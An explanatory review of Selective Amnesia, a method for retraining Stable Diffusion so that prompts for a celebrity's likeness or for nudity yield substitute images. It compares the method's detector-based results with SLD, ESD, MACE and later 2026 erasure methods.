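# Selective Amnesia on Stable Diffusion: Alvin Heng and Harold Soh's tests on celebrity likenesses and nudity

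## Why Selective Amnesia was made and how it replaces a concept

Selective Amnesia (SA) is a method for retraining an image generator so that a request for one chosen concept produces pictures of something else. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion (SD), a family of text-to-image models. Anyone can download SD's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Heng and Soh wanted prompts naming Brad Pitt to produce an unknown middle-aged man, and prompts asking for nudity to produce people in clothes. SA is a form of concept erasure, which means changing a trained generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer depicts a given person, style or subject.

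Alvin Heng was a doctoral student in computer science at the National University of Singapore, working with Harold Soh. They presented Selective Amnesia twice in 2023. *Continual Learning for Forgetting in Deep Generative Models*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, concentrated on deepfakes of celebrities. The fuller paper was a spotlight at the NeurIPS conference, where their slides listed deepfakes, fake news and nudity as the harms they had in mind.

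Someone with a photorealistic image generator can make convincing fake pictures of a real person, including nude ones. The obvious remedy is to remove that person, or all nudity, from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For Stable Diffusion, that would mean filtering a collection of over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The developer would also have to retrain the model each time another person asked to be left out. Heng and Soh therefore required their method to work from the trained model alone, without the original data.

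### How Stable Diffusion turns noise into a picture

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out, training takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

In Heng and Soh's experiments, the step number $t$ ran from 1 to 1,000. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so $x_1$ is almost the clean image and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

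Stable Diffusion adds compression and text. An encoder shrinks each image to a smaller array of numbers, its latent. The denoising network works on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The words of the prompt act on the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. At every step the software makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

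$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $s$ is the guidance scale, which Heng and Soh set to 7.5. A scale above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely than the network's unadjusted prediction would.

### The rival methods

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced, adds a third prediction to this calculation, based on a text description of the unwanted concept. The software steers away from this prediction, but only in the parts of the latent where the prompt would lead toward the concept. The steering can also start some steps late to preserve the picture's general composition. SLD doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no retraining, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the steering.

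Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) moves the subtraction into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained a second copy so that its prediction under the concept's name matched

$$n_0-\eta\,(n_c-n_0)$$

where $n_c$ and $n_0$ are the frozen copy's noise predictions with and without that name, and $\eta$ sets the strength. After training, the word that used to pull the image toward the concept pushes it away. The procedure took 1,000 small updates and no collected images, but it gives the user no say in what appears instead.

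Gandikota and colleagues also found that the effect of erasure depends on which layers are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it erases a concept when the prompt names it, which suits removing an artist's style. ESD-u trains only the other layers and works whether or not the prompt names the concept. They recommended it for nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that never mention it. ESD has remained a standard point of comparison. *FlowErase-OPD*, an August 2026 paper on newer kinds of generator, describes both variants among its baselines.

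Heng and Soh's nudity test also includes a comparison with SD v2.1, which represents the filtering of training data. Its developer, Stability AI, had trained version 2.0 on images that passed an automatic adult-content filter. Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, and they still found explicit images in the output. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a less aggressive setting in response to users. According to the model card, Microsoft Foundry's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the threshold on the detector's "unsafe" score was 0.1 at first but 0.98 for the last 155,000 training steps, which excludes only the images with the very highest scores. SD v2.1 is therefore a rather weak representative of data filtering, and outperforming it does not show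 that a method would outperform a strictly filtered model.

### The training objective

A neural network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose A, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning looks for ways to prevent it. Heng and Soh took two such tools and used them to protect everything in the model except one concept. Training maximises the following sum:

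$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;c\sim p_f}\log p(x|\theta,c)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;c\sim p_r}\log p(x|\theta,c)$$

The log-likelihood $\log p(x|\theta,c)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to image $x$ under prompt $c$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since retraining began.

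The first term takes its prompts from $p_f$, the list to forget, and its images from $q$, the surrogate, which is the set of substitute pictures the user has picked. The term grows as the model becomes more likely to produce a surrogate picture for a prompt on the list. In practice, this is ordinary training on deliberately mislabelled images. Heng and Soh used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of middle-aged men, labelled them with the prompt "Brad Pitt", and continued training the model.

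The last term is generative replay. Before retraining starts, the original model generates images for prompts unrelated to the concept. These images, paired with their prompts, are mixed into retraining to replace the missing training data and help the model retain what it should keep.

The middle term, the Fisher penalty, grows as weights move away from their old values. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), comparing it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. SA estimates each weight's stiffness, $F_i$, from images the model has made, as the average squared slope of the training measure with respect to that weight. $F_i$ is therefore larger for weights that strongly affect the output. The factor $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty.

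In a made-up example, $\lambda$ is 50 and two weights each move by 0.1. For an important weight with $F_i = 4$, the penalty is 50 × 4/2 × 0.01 = 1. For an unimportant weight with $F_i = 0.01$, it is 50 × 0.01/2 × 0.01 = 0.0025, which is 400 times smaller. The unimportant weight could move by 2, twenty times as far, before its penalty matched that of the important one. Retraining therefore makes most of its changes where they disturb other pictures least. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that penalizing changes to every weight equally holds the weights so firmly that the network cannot learn the new task properly.

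### Why SA does not simply push the concept down

The more direct course would be to lower the likelihood of the unwanted images. Heng and Soh's derivation in fact begins there. By Bayes' rule, the weights that best suit the remaining data alone are those that suit all the data, with a correction that subtracts the log-likelihood of the data to forget. The trouble is that nobody can compute this log-likelihood for a diffusion model, or for the simpler variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it from the code. Training uses a lower bound instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, gives the exact relation for the VAE:

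$$\log p(x) = \text{bound}(x) + \text{gap}(x),\qquad \text{gap}(x)\ge 0$$

The bound is a reconstruction term minus a divergence, which measures how far the encoder's codes stray from a simple reference distribution. For a diffusion model the corresponding bound is, apart from weighting and constants, minus the squared error of the noise prediction. (Heng and Soh's paper has a plus sign before the divergence and no minus sign before the squared error. Both are slips.)

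Lowering the bound may only widen the gap between it and the log-likelihood. Suppose a picture of the digit 0 has a log-likelihood of −100 and a bound of −102. Training could lower the bound to −500 by making the encoder much worse at encoding zeros, without changing the decoder. The log-likelihood would still be −100, and the VAE would still generate zeros, because it uses only its decoder to generate images. A diffusion model has a fixed noising process instead of a trained encoder, but its gap also depends on the denoising weights and can widen in the same way.

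Heng and Soh tried to make a VAE that draws handwritten digits forget 0 by directly lowering the bound. The model still drew zeros, and its other nine digits became much worse even though training included replay. The damage likely occurred because the bound has no minimum, so training can keep making predictions worse indefinitely.

Raising a bound is safer than lowering one. If training lifts the bound for a surrogate picture from −300 to −120, the log-likelihood of that picture must be at least −120. Because the probabilities of all possible images under one prompt add up to 1, giving more probability to the surrogate leaves less for the concept. Heng and Soh repeated the digit experiment with random pixels as the surrogate for 0. The model then drew noise when prompted for a 0 but could still draw the other digits.

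### What the theorem guarantees

Heng and Soh's Theorem 1 formalises this argument. It shows that the model that best fits the surrogate images under the forgotten prompts gives the concept's real images, on average, a log-likelihood no higher than the original model gave them. By a corollary, the drop equals the divergence between the concept's images and the surrogate's. For example, if the original model produces a recognisable likeness for a name nine times in ten, and the surrogate shows that likeness only one time in ten, the average log-likelihood falls by 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A surrogate further from the concept gives a larger drop, so random pixels would do better on this measure than images of a middle-aged man, but they would be useless as output for a prompt about a person.

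The theorem assumes that the original model reproduces its training distribution exactly. Most of the result follows from that alone, because no other weights can give images from that distribution a higher average log-likelihood than a perfect fit does. The corollary adds more, but it also requires a perfect fit to the surrogate, and no real network meets either condition.

The theorem describes the model that is optimal for the surrogate term alone. SA's full objective also contains the Fisher penalty and replay, which both pull the weights back toward their earlier values, so SA trains a different model. Heng and Soh give no proof for the three terms together.

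The theorem's most practical limit is that its averages cover only the forgotten prompts, and in the celebrity tests the forgotten prompt was the bare name. The theorem doesn't cover "Brad Pitt laughing in a park", or a prompt that describes the actor without naming him. Whether the erasure carries over to such prompts depends on how the network generalises, which only tests can establish. A lower average also isn't an average of zero, so even a forgotten prompt may occasionally produce the old likeness.

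### What replay contributes

Heng and Soh measured the separate parts of the objective on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a diffusion model on it to forget "airplane", again with random pixels as the surrogate, and checked the nine other classes with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced this measure. It passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the resulting features, with the subscript $w$ marking the real images:

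$$\text{FID}=\|m-m_w\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Identical statistics give a score of 0, and lower scores are better. A separate classifier estimated the probability that pictures made for "airplane" showed an airplane. Random guessing would give 0.1.

| Model | FID, nine kept classes | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| SA, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.700 |
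| SA, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| SA, λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.142 |
| SA, λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| SA, λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.737 |

With λ at 10, FID was 9.08 with replay and 126 without it. Both runs used the Fisher penalty, so the penalty alone does not protect the rest of the model. Weakening the penalty to λ = 1 while keeping replay did far less harm than removing replay. The high airplane probabilities at λ = 1 and without replay are harder to interpret, since a classifier trained only on photographs may assign high probabilities to noise.

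FID improved on the original's 9.67 and a measure of image fidelity rose from 0.390 to 0.412, but a measure of variety fell from 0.788 to 0.767. Heng and Soh attributed this to slight overfitting. On STL10, a similar dataset with larger images, FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0, which they attributed to having only 5,000 replay images.

### The recipe for Stable Diffusion

Heng and Soh used the same number of replay images, 5,000, for Stable Diffusion, where the images have to represent far more than ten classes of photographs. They generated the images with SD v1.4 from 5,000 random prompts written by the language model GPT-3.5, and used them both to compute the Fisher penalty and for replay. They chose v1.4 over newer versions because SLD and ESD were built on it. They set λ to 50, froze the image encoder and decoder, and trained only the denoising network between them. The forgotten prompts,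 the surrogate, the length of training and the choice of layers varied from test to test.

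## Replacing Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie with other people

Heng and Soh retrained one copy of SD v1.4 to forget "Brad Pitt" and another to forget "Angelina Jolie". The surrogate was 1,000 images that the original model had made from the prompt "a middle aged man" or "a middle aged woman". They made 200 training passes over these images and adjusted every layer of the denoising network. Training took about 20 hours on four RTX A6000 graphics cards, though preliminary runs got similar results in six hours on two.

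The prompt to forget was just the celebrity's name, while the test prompts used the name in longer requests to measure how well the erasure generalises. GPT-3.5 wrote 50 test prompts for each celebrity, and each system made 20 images per prompt, or 1,000 per celebrity. Heng and Soh compared SA with the original SD v1.4, SLD set to "Medium" to steer away from the name, and ESD-x trained to erase the name.

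### What the detector found

Heng and Soh scored the images with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD), an open-source program trained to recognise 2,306 celebrities. It first detects faces, then estimates the probability that each face belongs to a given celebrity. If an image contained several faces, they counted only the one with the highest probability for Pitt or Jolie, because usually only one person in a group would be the celebrity. They reported the share of images with no face and, for the rest, the average probability of the target celebrity, called the GCD score.

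| System | Pitt: no face | Pitt: GCD score (standard deviation) | Jolie: no face | Jolie: GCD score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 10.4% | 0.606 (0.424) | 11.7% | 0.738 (0.454) |
| SLD Medium | 14.1% | 0.00474 (0.0354) | 11.9% | 0.0329 (0.129) |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.0201 (0.109) | 32.6% | 0.0335 (0.153) |
| SA | 5.8% | 0.0752 (0.193) | 4.4% | 0.0774 (0.213) |

SA cut the score by about seven-eighths for Pitt and nine-tenths for Jolie, but the other two methods cut it further. However, about a third of ESD-x's images had no face, compared with about one in twenty of SA's, a lower rate than the original model's.

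The GCD score ignores faceless images, so SA could look worse only because it draws more faces. Multiplying the score by the share of images with a face gives the average over all 1,000 images, with faceless images counted as zero. For Pitt, this average is 0.071 for SA (0.942 × 0.0752), 0.543 for the original model, 0.013 for ESD-x and 0.004 for SLD. SA therefore still clearly trails ESD-x and SLD on removal.

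The ranking changes if the aim is a picture of a person who isn't Pitt, with SA narrowly ahead of SLD. Multiplying the share of images with a face by one minus the score gives 0.87 for SA, 0.85 for SLD and 0.64 for ESD-x.

The standard deviations are larger than the averages for all three erasure methods. Heng and Soh explain that most faces had very low probabilities and a few had very high ones. An average of 0.0752 therefore doesn't mean that every face looked slightly like Pitt. If 13% of the faces had scored 0.57 and the rest zero, the average and the standard deviation would have been about the same. At most 15% of SA's faces can have scored 0.5 or more, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 0.0752. (The 0.454 for the original model on Jolie must be a slip. Probabilities that average 0.738 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.44.)

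### How far the detector can settle it

Since a few high-scoring faces account for much of the average, Heng and Soh looked at the five highest-scoring images from each method. They judged that at most one of SA's five might be mistaken for Brad Pitt, and that SA's were no closer to him than the other methods' top images. They judged the Jolie images similarly. They also found that SLD's faces tended to be distorted and low-quality, and suspected that this explained its low scores. ESD-x sometimes drew scenes unrelated to the prompt.

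These observations make SA's deficit less worrying, but they come from the method's developers. Checking the highest-scoring images also cannot reveal a likeness that the detector missed. Heng and Soh did not ask other people to rate the pictures, and left human assessment to future work. They tested only two celebrities, while a retest by other researchers covered ten.

More recent work supports their caution about the detector. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased Taylor Swift from SD v1.4 and then tried to bring the likeness back. They examined all eight images that the GIPHY detector still labelled as Swift in three of these tests and found no recognisable likeness. *TEA* (2026), a paper on erasing up to ten celebrities at once, points out that a method can also lower the recognition rate simply by producing images without faces. The detector is good enough to show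 that SA removed most of the likeness, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a score of 0.08 from a clear face is worse than 0.005 from a distorted one.

### The clown version

Heng and Soh also retrained the model with pictures of a "male clown" or a "female clown" as the surrogate. They wanted to show that the user can choose what replaces the celebrity, even if the replacement is unrelated to the original. In a footnote, they said they did not mean to suggest that the celebrities are clowns.

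The published samples use prompts such as "Brad Pitt laughing in a park" and "Angelina Jolie holding a bouquet of flowers". Heng and Soh judged by eye that the clowns appeared realistically in a variety of settings, but gave no detector scores for them. Heavy make-up can hide a likeness, so a low score would have shown little. The clown samples are better evidence that the method can control what replaces a celebrity than that it removes the celebrity's likeness from the model.

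### Effects on other celebrities

Retraining a model to forget one person can change how it draws others. Heng and Soh prompted the model that had forgotten Jolie for pictures of Jennifer Aniston, Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan "on stage". Aniston's face changed slightly, while Winfrey's and Chan's barely changed. Heng and Soh called this effect "concept leakage" and suggested that the model associates Aniston more strongly with Jolie because both are women of similar ethnicity.

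Heng and Soh then trained a second version, changing only the cross-attention layers. It drew all three celebrities as accurately as the original SD v1.4. This fits Gandikota and colleagues' advice for concepts named in the prompt.

A prompt can produce a celebrity's likeness without naming them. Jolie played the title role in the film *Maleficent*, and the original model used her likeness when Heng and Soh prompted it for a realistic portrayal of the film. When SA was applied to every layer, the model put the middle-aged woman or the clown in the role instead. Training only the cross-attention layers generalised less well to such prompts, although Heng and Soh described this evidence as anecdotal.

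Heng and Soh recommended training every layer for a good balance, if the user can accept slight changes to closely related people. If sparing other people matters most, they recommended training only the cross-attention layers, although forgetting then works less well for prompts that omit the name. The scores for Pitt and Jolie come from SA with every layer trained and from ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention layers, so the two methods were at different points on this trade-off. Heng and Soh published no scores for other celebrities that would show the effect of each choice.

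*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) later measured this spill-over and attributed it to all identities sharing the model's general knowledge of faces. It tested two methods of removing Bruce Lee and used FID to check pictures of four other people. Tom Cruise's pictures had the worst FID with both methods, at 13.11 and 5.89. Those of Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway ranged from 3.29 to 6.68 across both methods. Cruise was the only man among the four, which fits Heng and Soh's explanation, but four people are too few to confirm it.

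Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, tested their method on SD v1.4 with eight target people, each with four similar people to preserve, such as Emma Stone and Natalie Portman for Scarlett Johansson. Like SLD, the method acts only while the model is running, but it adjusts the internal representation of the prompt. They used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after the adjustment. Average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the people to preserve. The average for the targets excludes the 20.8% of target images in which face detection failed.

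Their work also shows how a description can stand in for a name. The method measures how strongly a prompt points to the target and uses that signal to set how much to change. For Elon Musk, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. A method that uses this signal can respond to descriptions without changing every face, which might ease the trade-off that Heng and Soh described. However, Shivam and colleagues showed only example pictures of erasure from such descriptions, and they found that some pairs, such as Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, remain hard to separate.

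### Erasing a hundred people at once

A company that offers an image generator could receive requests from many people to be erased, but SA needed a long training run for one name. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) erased up to 100 celebrities from a single copy of SD v1.4. They chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY detector could recognise in the original model's pictures, then divided them into 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They tested 1, 5, 10 and 100 erasures and counted how often the detector's first guess was correct.

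Inside the model, the words around a celebrity's name in a prompt pick up information about the name, which can be enough by itself to reproduce the person's likeness. MACE first uses a direct calculation to change the cross-attention layers so that these words are processed as if the prompt had contained a generic term instead of the name. It then trains a small add-on for each celebrity to weaken the name's influence on the part of the image where the person appears. This training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a vague outline of a face turns into a particular person. The aim is to remove Bill Clinton, for example, without also changing Bill Murray. Finally, MACE calculates a single set of weights that combines the add-ons.

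With 100 people erased, recognition of those people fell from 96.48% to 4.31%, while recognition of the 100 others fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. When Lu and colleagues instead combined the add-ons with a simple weighted average and dropped the focus on later steps, recognition of the erased people fell to 0.08%, but recognition of the others fell to 32.16%. This version would have scored better on a test that covered only the erased names.

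Both versions of ESD produced fewer faces, as ESD-x had in Heng and Soh's test. Lu and colleagues did not include SA in the celebrity comparison, so their results don't show how well SA would work with 100 names. MACE's overall performance declined as the number of erasures rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warned that this could limit attempts to erase thousands.

### Newer models in 2026

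Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also tested the removal of Pitt and Jolie, using faster models derived from Stable Diffusion that make an image in about four steps instead of 50. Their method, CePU, uses pairs of images in which one shows the celebrity and the other is an edited version that keeps the layout but removes the likeness. It trains the model to favour the edited version. Like SA, it gives the model an explicit replacement to learn from.

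In one of these models, DreamShaper-V8-LCM, the GIPHY detector originally recognised Jolie in 61% of her images and other celebrities in 68% of theirs. ESD-x reduced recognition of Jolie to zero, but recognition of the others fell to 20%. CePU also reached zero for Jolie and kept the others at 55%. It did less well on the earlier DreamShaper-V7-LCM, where the detector still recognised Jolie in 19% of images. ESD-x reached zero there too, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 69% to 26%. Complete removal of the target is no longer unusual in these tests, and the methods differ mainly in how much they reduce recognition of other celebrities.

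Xiang and colleagues took the idea of replacement further by making 50 pairs of images with the same pose, clothing and scene, but with Taylor Swift's face in one and an invented person's in the other. Training on these pairs cut the detector's recognition rate on ordinary prompts from 100% to zero, compared with 38% for ESD. SA's surrogate pictures of middle-aged people had no such matching scenes, so they gave the model less information about what to leave unchanged.

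*GEM* (2026) tests removing Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel from FLUX, an image generator newer than Stable Diffusion, and checks whether Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama remain recognisable. GEM left two detections of the target in 100 images and scored 90 for retention of the other three, compared with 100 for the unedited model. A rival method removed the target completely but reduced retention to about 31.

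Video generators are tested the same way, with the detector checking individual frames. *FADE* (2026) erased 30 celebrities at once from the video model Wan2.1. The detector then recognised those celebrities 6.4% of the time. For ten people the model was meant to keep, the detector's recognition rate fell from 90.8% to 86.1%.

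## Reducing nudity and measuring it on the I2P prompts

Nudity is harder to remove than a celebrity because a prompt can produce it without mentioning it. Naming a painter known for nudes may be enough. Heng and Soh called nudity a "global" concept and a specific person, such as Brad Pitt, a "local" one.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, call nudity more abstract than a style or an object because it depends on a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. They found that Diff-QuickFix, an existing method that edits one early layer of the text encoder (the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers), gave different results for styles and nudity. When it removed a painting style, 96% of the images requested in that style no longer showed it, and a classifier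 still recognised 94% of images in other styles. When it removed nudity, the share of images flagged as nude on 931 prompts fell from 25% to 7%, but the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273.

### Training the model to draw clothed people

Heng and Soh used SA to make Stable Diffusion forget four prompts: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". As the surrogate, they used pictures that SD v1.4 had made from the prompt "a person wearing clothes". During training, they paired these pictures with the four words at random. They trained for 500 passes, compared with 200 for each celebrity.

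Heng and Soh trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as Gandikota and colleagues had recommended for nudity. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues similarly trained layers outside cross-attention to erase nudity, but trained the attention layers to erase Taylor Swift.

Heng and Soh compared Selective Amnesia with the original SD v1.4, SD v2.1, SLD and ESD-u. SD v2.1 was trained on partly filtered data. SLD, at its "Medium" setting, steered away from the same four words. For ESD-u, Heng and Soh downloaded the published model, which Gandikota and colleagues had trained on the single word "nudity".

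### What I2P and NudeNet measure

I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that Schramowski and colleagues introduced with SLD. The prompts cover seven categories of inappropriate content, so many of them are unrelated to nudity. Each prompt comes with a seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. Heng and Soh used these seeds to make one image per prompt, so that every system began from the same noise for a given prompt.

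Heng and Soh checked the images with NudeNet, an automatic detector that labels body parts as covered or exposed and gives each detection a probability. They counted only exposed parts with a probability of at least 0.6, the default threshold. The results count body parts rather than images, so a single picture showing two armpits, a belly and two breasts could add five detections.

| Exposed body part, I2P | SD v1.4 | SD v2.1 | SLD Medium | ESD-u | SA |
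|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 214 | 191 | 58 | 60 | 72 |
| Belly | 171 | 124 | 60 | 17 | 77 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Feet | 39 | 30 | 15 | 9 | 25 |
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | 42 | 26 | 83 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 12 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 809 | 555 | 204 | 133 | 292 |
| Reduction from SD v1.4 | – | 31% | 75% | 84% | 64% |

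SA removed 64% of the detections, about twice the reduction in SD v2.1 but less than SLD or ESD-u. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 424 of the original model's 809 detections, and many people would not consider showing them nudity. Without them, the reductions are 69% for SA, 82% for SLD and 88% for ESD-u, so the ranking stays the same.

ESD-u may lead partly because some of its images ignore the prompt. Heng and Soh found that it tended to generate arbitrary images, while SA's images stayed related to the prompt. A landscape generated in place of a person contains no exposed body parts, so it counts as a success. Heng and Soh reported how many images lacked a face in the celebrity test, but they published no comparable figure for the nudity test.

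### Asking for nudity directly

Heng and Soh also made 1,000 images with each system from the prompt "a photo of a naked person" and counted body parts in the same way.

| Exposed body part, direct prompt | SD v1.4 | SD v2.1 | SLD Medium | ESD-u | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 1,013 | 858 | 360 | 86 | 204 |
| Belly | 753 | 659 | 369 | 56 | 172 |
| Buttocks | 110 | 149 | 38 | 7 | 15 |
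| Feet | 116 | 120 | 56 | 35 | 105 |
| Female breasts | 1,389 | 685 | 351 | 55 | 245 |
| Female genitalia | 453 | 201 | 115 | 5 | 27 |
| Male breasts | 8 | 110 | 73 | 10 | 0 |
| Male genitalia | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,845 | 2,785 | 1,363 | 254 | 768 |
| Reduction from SD v1.4 | – | 28% | 65% | 93% | 80% |

SA's reduction rose from 64% on I2P to 80% on this prompt, while SLD's fell from 75% to 65%. The prompt contains "naked", one of the four words that SA had trained the model to associate with clothed people. Heng and Soh found that the I2P prompts that still produced nude images after SA generally had no explicit terms, but named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity. Theorem 1 covers only the forgotten prompts, so it doesn't apply to a painter's name. Training the layers outside cross-attention evidently extended much of the erasure to such prompts, but not all of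 it.

SLD steers images away from its own description of nudity and doesn't need a particular word in the prompt, so it can counter nudity that results from a painter's name. But its steering has limited strength, and a prompt that explicitly requests a naked person works against it throughout generation, which probably explains why SLD did worse on the direct prompt.

Another explanation Heng and Soh offered for the I2P ranking is that SLD and ESD both exploit the way Stable Diffusion combines noise predictions with and without a prompt, whereas SA is a general method for several kinds of model. That might explain why ESD-u did best on both tests, but not why SLD did worse than SA on the direct prompt.

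SA did not fully erase nudity, even when the prompt contained a forgotten word. NudeNet found 245 exposed female breasts in SA's 1,000 images, or about one image in eight if each of those images showed two. The count of exposed feet fell only from 116 to 105, perhaps because a clothed person can be barefoot.

Heng and Soh concluded that SA seems better at removing local concepts than global ones, and suggested combining its control over the replacement with ESD's broader erasure. The difference between their tests may exaggerate the gap between local and global concepts. Every celebrity test prompt contained the forgotten name, just as the direct nudity prompt contained "naked". They ran no large celebrity test with prompts that leave out the name, which would have been closer to I2P. SA with every layer trained did replace Jolie in response to a prompt about *Maleficent* that didn't name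 her, but one example can't show how often that would happen.

### Errors in the counts

Heng and Soh looked through SA's I2P images and found that only 10 of NudeNet's 16 detections of female genitalia were correct. NudeNet also labelled some male chests as female breasts, which may be why SA's count of male breasts is zero. Correcting those labels would leave SA's total unchanged, and removing the six false detections would lower it only from 292 to 286. Heng and Soh reported no such check for the other systems, so correcting only SA's total would make the comparison less fair.

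*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a test of a nudity detector on images chosen for their clear nudity, with a manual review of 1,800 detected items. The detector missed some exposed body parts and reported others that weren't there, so the true number of exposed parts in SA's images could be higher or lower than NudeNet's count.

Few I2P prompts produce nudity, which also weakens the comparison. The original model's 809 detections came from at most 809 of the 4,703 images, so at least 3,894 images (83%) had none. The comparison therefore depends on a minority of the prompts, and a few images with many exposed parts can noticeably change a total as small as ESD-u's 133.

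### How later papers reused SA's total

Several later papers list SA's 292 detections beside their own results. Lu and colleagues, who used the same four words and the same threshold for their method MACE, state that they took SA's figure from the original paper. They ran the other systems themselves and counted 743 detections for SD v1.4, 586 for SD v2.1, 212 for SLD and 123 for ESD-u. These totals are within about 8% of Heng and Soh's, which supports the original measurements of those systems but does not show whether SA's own result can be reproduced. Against Lu and colleagues' baseline of 743, SA's reduction would be 61%.

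*RealEra* (2024) also lists 292 for SA, with the same breakdown by body part. Its rows for the original model, SLD and both versions of ESD exactly match those of Lu and colleagues, which would be very unlikely if someone had run the systems again. The rows for SLD and ESD in *SAEmnesia* (2025) match as well. So SA's total in these comparisons comes from a single measurement by its developers.

Lu and colleagues also used captions from a standard photo collection to measure how erasing nudity affected ordinary pictures. FID was 14.04 for SD v1.4, 15.10 for ESD-u and 16.34 for SLD. They left SA's entry blank, and Heng and Soh had published no FID for their Stable Diffusion tests.

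### Why counts from different papers don't compare

Authors choose different thresholds and different body parts, which can change the result more than an erasure method does. The same unmodified model, SD v1.4, has produced these results on the full I2P set:

| Source | Threshold | What it counts | Result for SD v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heng and Soh | 0.6 | Nine kinds of exposed part | 809 detections |
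| Lu and colleagues | 0.6 | Eight kinds of exposed part | 743 detections |
| *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) | 0.75 | Six kinds of exposed part | 209 detections |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.45 | Images showing breasts or genitalia | 17.8% of images |

The 209 detections for the unmodified model cannot be meaningfully compared with the 292 that SA left under Heng and Soh's settings, because the two counts used different thresholds and lists of body parts. The lower count for the unmodified model is therefore not evidence that SA added nudity.

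The percentage from Lee and colleagues corresponds to about 837 images. Heng and Soh found only 345 detections of the same four body parts, male and female breasts and genitalia, across all their images. Lee and colleagues' lower threshold probably accounts for much of the gap. Percentage reductions from a baseline measured the same way are safer to compare than raw counts, although they still depend on which body parts the authors include.

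### Vision-language judges

Because NudeNet makes errors, some recent studies use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image, alongside NudeNet or instead of it. To count only recognisable female breasts, genitalia, anuses and bare buttocks, Xiang and colleagues combined NudeNet's score with a vision-language model's answers to two questions. On ordinary prompts for nudity, NudeNet alone, at a threshold of 0.45, flagged 94.1% of SD v1.4's cases, while the combined rule flagged 35.6%.

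The gap was also wide for their own erased model. In one set of 118 attempts to bring nudity back, NudeNet flagged 36 and the combined rule flagged none. The false alarms included blurred areas, male torsos, covered people, armour and puppets. An erasure method that replaces nudity with blur or clothing can therefore score worse on NudeNet than a person would judge it.

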